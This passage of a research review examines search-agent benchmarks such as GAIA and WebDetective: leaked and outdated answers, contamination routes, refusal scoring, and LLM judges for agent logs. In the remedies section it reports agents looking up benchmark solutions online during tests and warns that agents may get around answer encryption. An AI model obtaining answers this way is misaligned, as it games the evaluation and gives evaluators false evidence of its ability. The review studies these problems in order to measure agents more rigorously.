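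Faulty keys can also make the difference between two agents look smaller. If neither agent ever matches a faulty key, a 10-point lead on the questions with correct keys becomes about 8.4 points on the full validation set.

Outdated answers also complicate the comparison with people. GAIA's human score of 92% dates from 2023, when the sources were current. People answering the same validation questions today would probably match fewer of the old answers, even if they searched just as well.

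### Remedies and their limits

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) draw on a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks, including GAIA, to create a checklist that covers both leaks and faulty keys. They advise benchmark makers to keep agents away from the reference answers, freeze the test environment at release, and verify the answer key.

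GAIA's validation set falls short on the first two points because agents search the live web, where some of the set's answers have appeared. Two annotators checked each new question in 2023, but later changes to the web can still make the answer key wrong. A fixed document collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, avoids most of these problems but makes the search less realistic.

The simplest remedy for tests on the live web is to block pages that contain the answers. A blocklist works only for pages someone has already found, and Anthropic had to update its list after the improved program flagged more cases. Blocking all of Hugging Face catches more copies, but it could also remove a page that an agent legitimately needs. Han and colleagues tried excluding pages published after the benchmark, but some pages don't provide dates, and this filter wouldn't work for questions about recent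 events.

Restricting access to a dataset helps only if everyone who copies it also restricts their copy. *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)*, a third-party copy of the GAIA questions, is restricted as GAIA's terms require. But Han and colleagues found open copies of HLE and GPQA, whose official versions were restricted. Some uploaders had even removed the "canary string", distinctive text that lets developers find the questions and exclude them from training data.

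Keeping the answers private, as GAIA does for its official leaderboard, protects better against leaks but makes errors in the answer key much harder for outsiders to find. Researchers who want to score their own runs still need the public questions.

Private test sets don't prevent every kind of contamination either. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five routes by which a model can gain an unfair advantage:

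1. It trained on the test questions.
2. It trained on the documents behind them.
3. It trained on later reports of an outcome it is supposed to predict.
4. It trained on many questions of the same kind.
5. It obtained the answers during the test.

They argue that a private test set closes only the first route. For a search agent, it also makes the fifth less likely, but someone could still work out the answers and post them online.

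Another option is to encrypt the published answers, as BrowseComp's makers did. This keeps the answers from appearing in search results as plain text, but evaluators need a way to decrypt them, and anyone who does can post a readable copy. Han and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may get around simple encryption.

New questions, such as those in LiveBrowseComp, are free of leaked answers for a while, but they take a lot of work to write, and each new set must be checked. Answers about recent events may also go out of date sooner, so replacing old questions can reduce leaks but make errors in the answer key more common.

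Published logs let other people look for leaks after a test. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI systems, used a language model to search its own test logs in 2025 and had people confirm the cases it reported. It found agents looking up solutions online, but warned that its tool could have missed other cases. Published logs can also contain test questions and answers that a later agent could find.

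Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators should report, for each run, their precautions against the agent obtaining the answers, because whether it does depends on the model, its tools and the web at that time. This seems right, but few evaluators do it. Among 21 documents describing tests in which the model could have obtained answers from outside, only one fully described the precautions. The count is uncertain because the two people who coded the documents agreed on this point only 55% of the time. Readers of a typical benchmark score therefore have little way to tell whether the agent found the answers online.

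## What the record of a search shows

Researchers can use the same logs that reveal leaked answers to trace a wrong answer back to the step that caused it. A log usually contains the agent's plan, its queries, the search results, the pages it opened, its notes and its final answer.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* traces five wrong answers from the search records. In three runs, no page with the answer appeared in the search results. Better queries would help only with these three. In the fourth run, the results included three of the four relevant pages, but the agent opened none of them and answered Faisal Mosque instead of Taj-ul-Masajid. In the fifth, the agent opened a section containing the correct answer, "Red", but answered "white".

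*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates system errors, such as a malformed tool call or a website that blocks automated visitors, from task errors, such as stopping too early or relying on a search snippet without opening the page. Simple rules can catch many system errors, but finding task errors requires a person or a language model to read the log.

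### Questions that hint at their own solution

A log is weak evidence of how well an agent plans if the question already lays out the steps. The wording of the perfume question, for instance, shows that the agent must find the singer first and then the birthplace.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "path hinting" for questions that list every lookup in order. Its example is "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" The paper says HotpotQA has this weakness. BrowseComp has a different one, which the paper calls "specification hinting". A question of this kind might ask for a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. The agent can look for someone who fits the description without working out which connections matter.

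Song and colleagues released a benchmark called WebDetective in October 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Its questions contain neither kind of hint. The version about the Cornes family is just "Who is Kane Cornes's father?" One lookup might answer this on the real Wikipedia, so the researchers made a controlled copy that hides the direct route. The agent has to discover that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes, and that her husband is Graham Cornes. Each name on this path stays hidden until the agent opens the page before it.

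To write the questions for the preprint *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), the team started with one-step questions about Wikipedia, removed the direct link to the answer, and had a program find the shortest remaining path. They kept a question only if the model Qwen3-235B failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed when any one piece was missing. Two people then reviewed about 450 questions and kept 200. The preprint gives an average of 2.85 hops per question, but its breakdown (55% with two hops, 31% with three and 14% with more) suggests a slightly lower average, unless nearly all the questions in the last group have six.

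WebDetective tests whether an agent can find an indirect route to an answer, which matters when the obvious page is missing. But the difficulty is artificial, and some of the routes give weaker evidence than they seem to. The Cornes path, for example, would lead to the wrong man if Kane and Chad were half-brothers with different fathers. An agent that declined to answer because of that possibility would lose a point.

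### Finding evidence, using it and declining to answer

WebDetective first checks whether the agent had enough evidence. For each link in the path to the answer, either the agent must have opened the right page or the model must give the fact correctly when prompted for it separately. An agent that took another route also counts as having enough evidence if a judge can answer the question from the pages it opened. The benchmark then records whether the agent answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.

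Song and colleagues summarize these results in two F1 scores:

use of evidence = 2 × correct answers with enough evidence / (questions with enough evidence + questions attempted)

good refusal = 2 × refusals without enough evidence / (questions without enough evidence + all refusals)

These scores are hard to interpret on their own, so the table gives the question counts that reproduce them for six of the 25 models tested, all from 2025.

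| Model | Accuracy | Enough evidence: right | Enough evidence: wrong | Enough evidence: declined | Not enough: right | Not enough: wrong | Not enough: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 83 | 56 | 3 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 88 | 69 | 1 | 13 | 27 | 2 |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 84 | 34 | 30 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 75 | 47 | 26 | 14 | 25 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 21.5% | 41 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 51 | 2 |
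| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 13.5% | 18 | 25 | 66 | 9 | 24 | 58 |

Of the other models, o3 scored 53.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.5%, and the remaining 17 scored between 12.5% and 33.5%. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

GPT-5 and Grok-4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave 96 wrong answers and Grok-4 gave 50. Grok-4 declined to answer 49 questions, while GPT-5 declined only three. Someone who acts on the answers would probably be better off with Grok-4, although it declined 30 questions for which it had enough evidence.

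GPT-5 had enough evidence in 70 of its 99 failures, so better searching alone wouldn't fix most of them. Song and colleagues also gave each model only the useful pages from its own runs. The reported rates imply that GPT-5 could then answer about 52 of those 70 questions, but Qwen3-235B could answer only about 28 of the 104 it had failed despite having enough evidence. Failed searches and irrelevant pages seem to have been GPT-5's main problem, while Qwen mostly couldn't combine the facts even when given only the useful pages.

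The refusal score is less convincing. Doubao 1.6 Flash has the highest, 54%, because it declined 124 of the 200 questions, even though it had enough evidence for more than half of those 124. If it had declined all 200, its score would have been about 63%. Song and colleagues recognize this risk, and their combined score gives little credit to agents that rarely find enough evidence.

The score also penalizes remembered answers. o3-Pro was right on 29 questions for which it supposedly lacked evidence, and each counts as a failure to decline. It may have known the answers, since the separate memory checks cover the links in the path, not the question itself. Qwen3-235B got only two such questions right, probably because the team had used a version of that model to screen out questions answerable from memory. Some of o3-Pro's lead over Qwen may therefore come from the screening.

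The team also built EvidenceLoop, an agent that stores its evidence and checks each claim before answering. It raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 20% to 25%, a gain of ten questions. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since EvidenceLoop runs three searches in parallel for up to three rounds.

### Grading GAIA logs

GAIA has no hidden paths to check an agent against, so someone has to read the logs. The earlier TRAIL project collected 117 logs of Hugging Face's Open Deep Research agent working on GAIA questions, and experts marked 570 errors in them. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the data company Snowflake, used these logs to test language models as graders. GPA stands for "goal, plan, action".

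They wrote a separate judge prompt for each aspect of the agent's work, prepared the prompts on 58 logs and tested them on the other 59. Those 59 logs contain 281 marked errors, many of them in more than one category.

| What the judge checks | Marked errors in this category | Share it caught | Share of its catches in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 76% |
| Tool calls | 128 | 97% | 88% |
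| Efficiency | 119 | 93% | 76% |
| Choice of tool | 104 | 97% | 65% |
| Following the plan | 65 | 89% | 52% |
| Quality of the plan | 14 | 71% | 37% |

Together the judges caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%) and identified the right step for 241 (86%). A single judge looking for every kind of error caught at most 154 and identified the right step for at most 138. Dividing the work helped, although the specialized judges were also given example errors and had several chances to catch each error.

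It isn't clear how many false alarms the judges raised, which matters because a judge that flagged every step would catch every error but be useless. Jia and colleagues say that their precision figures, shown in the last column, count flags on unmarked errors as mistakes. But the figures fit a calculation that includes only the 281 marked errors. If so, a judge could have flagged many sound steps without lowering its precision.

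The 95% may also be too high, because people decided whether a judge's comment matched a marked error. When a language model made that decision, the share of tool-call errors counted as caught fell from 97% to 79%.

A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people. The efficiency judge gave a log nearly the same score each time, but its score on a three-point scale matched the human score in only 36% of the test logs. Plan quality had the lowest catch rate and few errors to test on, so the study provides much better evidence about grading tool calls than about grading plans.

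### Where failures begin

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a much larger collection, with 1,243 failed runs. Eight open models attempted questions from BrowseComp and four similar benchmarks, all in the same scaffold. Annotators assigned each run one cause, the earliest mistake that led to the wrong answer.

| Earliest cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled the possible answers, for example by settling on one too soon | 338 | 27% |
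| Never looked for the decisive evidence | 284 | 23% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 238 | 19% |
| Relied on a source without checking it | 205 | 16% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person or thing | 141 | 11% |
| Gave an answer without support, for no more specific reason | 37 | 3% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures. This seems to contradict Liu and Zhu, who found that missing evidence accounted for 52% to 64% of errors in five of their six agents.

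The two studies mostly differ in what they count. Suppose an agent settles on the wrong footballer early and spends the rest of the run reading about him. Liang and colleagues would say it mishandled the possible answers, while Liu and Zhu would say it never found the evidence, because the right page never appeared. Both descriptions are true. In Liang and colleagues' data, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25% of failures, which fits Liu and Zhu's results reasonably well.

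Liang and colleagues also dropped 431 failed runs, including some in which the search tool returned nothing useful. Even if all 431 were retrieval failures, the share of retrieval failures would rise only to 43%, so the definitions affect it more than the selection of runs does.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, divided 2,790 runs on GAIA, BrowseComp and xBench into short stages and marked the harmful ones. They found errors in 2.9% of retrieval stages, 60.5% of stages in which the agent chose an answer, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. The low retrieval figure depends on their decision not to count a failed search as an error in itself, so it does not by itself show that searching is the easy part. *QREF* (2026), which does count poor queries, found that 47% of query batches in runs by the agent WebSailor had at least one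 fault, such as being too vague or repeating an earlier search.

These studies agree that agents often fail even after finding a useful page. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests agents on Korean questions, also found many failures after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

Searching more doesn't reliably help. In Liu and Zhu's tests, GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33. In successful runs, the agent usually found its evidence early and stopped soon afterwards. Zheng and colleagues cited DeepResearcher's growing number of tool calls as a sign that it was learning to search, but the increase could equally mean that an agent is struggling to find the evidence it needs.

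### What a log can't settle

A question can have several good solutions, so a grader who expects one path will mark some good searches as faulty. One WebDetective question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The reference path goes through the single on which the song first appeared, but an agent can also open the page for the band, Belle and Sebastian, and look through its albums. WebDetective accepts both routes. Jia and colleagues don't compare logs with a reference path, which avoids the problem but leaves more to the judge's opinion.

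A written plan may also have little to do with what the agent did. *Plan Before Search* (2026) describes a small model that learned to produce its reasoning in the required format, but the reasoning had no connection to its planned sub-questions or the evidence it retrieved. Someone grading the plan alone might give it full marks. Deleting evidence and rerunning the model, as Tao and colleagues did, is a better test of what an answer depends on. Many commercial models also hide their reasoning, so Liang and colleagues left such models out.

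Labelling steps takes a lot of work. The seven experts who labelled Wang and colleagues' 2,790 runs each spent more than 300 hours, or an average of at least 45 minutes per run, even though language models had already suggested where the errors might be. Liang and colleagues had only one person label each run, so we can't tell from their study how often a second person would have chosen a different cause.

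Automatic graders aren't yet good enough to replace this work. The best one in Liang and colleagues' tests found the exact step in 45% of runs and the right cause in 55%. Wang and colleagues' best grader identified the first error in only 24%. Jia and colleagues report 86% for locating errors, but their task was easier because judges could flag many steps, and any flag on a marked error counted as a success.

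### Scoring answers or steps

The main argument for scoring only the final answer is that the user asked for an answer. An agent that finds McComb, Mississippi by an odd route has still answered the question. Short answers are also easy to check, and judges agree with people far more often about final answers than about individual steps. If developers trained agents on step scores, the agents might learn to write tidy plans that don't improve their searches.

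An agent can give the right answer for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues found at least one harmful step in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. In one successful run, the agent correctly named an essay about the Crimean War, but the evidence in its log didn't support that answer, so a user who needed to cite sources couldn't rely on it.

Step labels can also help an agent recover from a failed run. Liang and colleagues took 213 of Kimi K2.6's failed runs on LiveBrowseComp and had GPT-5.5 find the first serious mistake in each and suggest what to do differently. Kimi then continued from that point and answered 37 of the questions correctly. Starting again fixed 20, and a general instruction to reconsider, inserted at the same point, fixed 12. The diagnosis therefore seems to have contained useful information, though some of the benefit may come from using a stronger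 model to give the advice. The method also requires knowing which runs failed, so the resulting 45% accuracy isn't comparable with an ordinary single-attempt score.

The final answer is still the better basis for ranking agents, because step scores depend too much on who defines and grades the steps. But an accuracy score is nearly useless for deciding what to fix without the logs. Evaluators could also reasonably report how many correct answers the retrieved evidence supports, which requires checking one conclusion per run instead of every step.

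Rerunning an agent on questions it answered correctly could show whether flawed steps matter when the answer is right. If the agent failed more often on questions where its first run included a harmful step, step labels would help predict which correct answers it can repeat.
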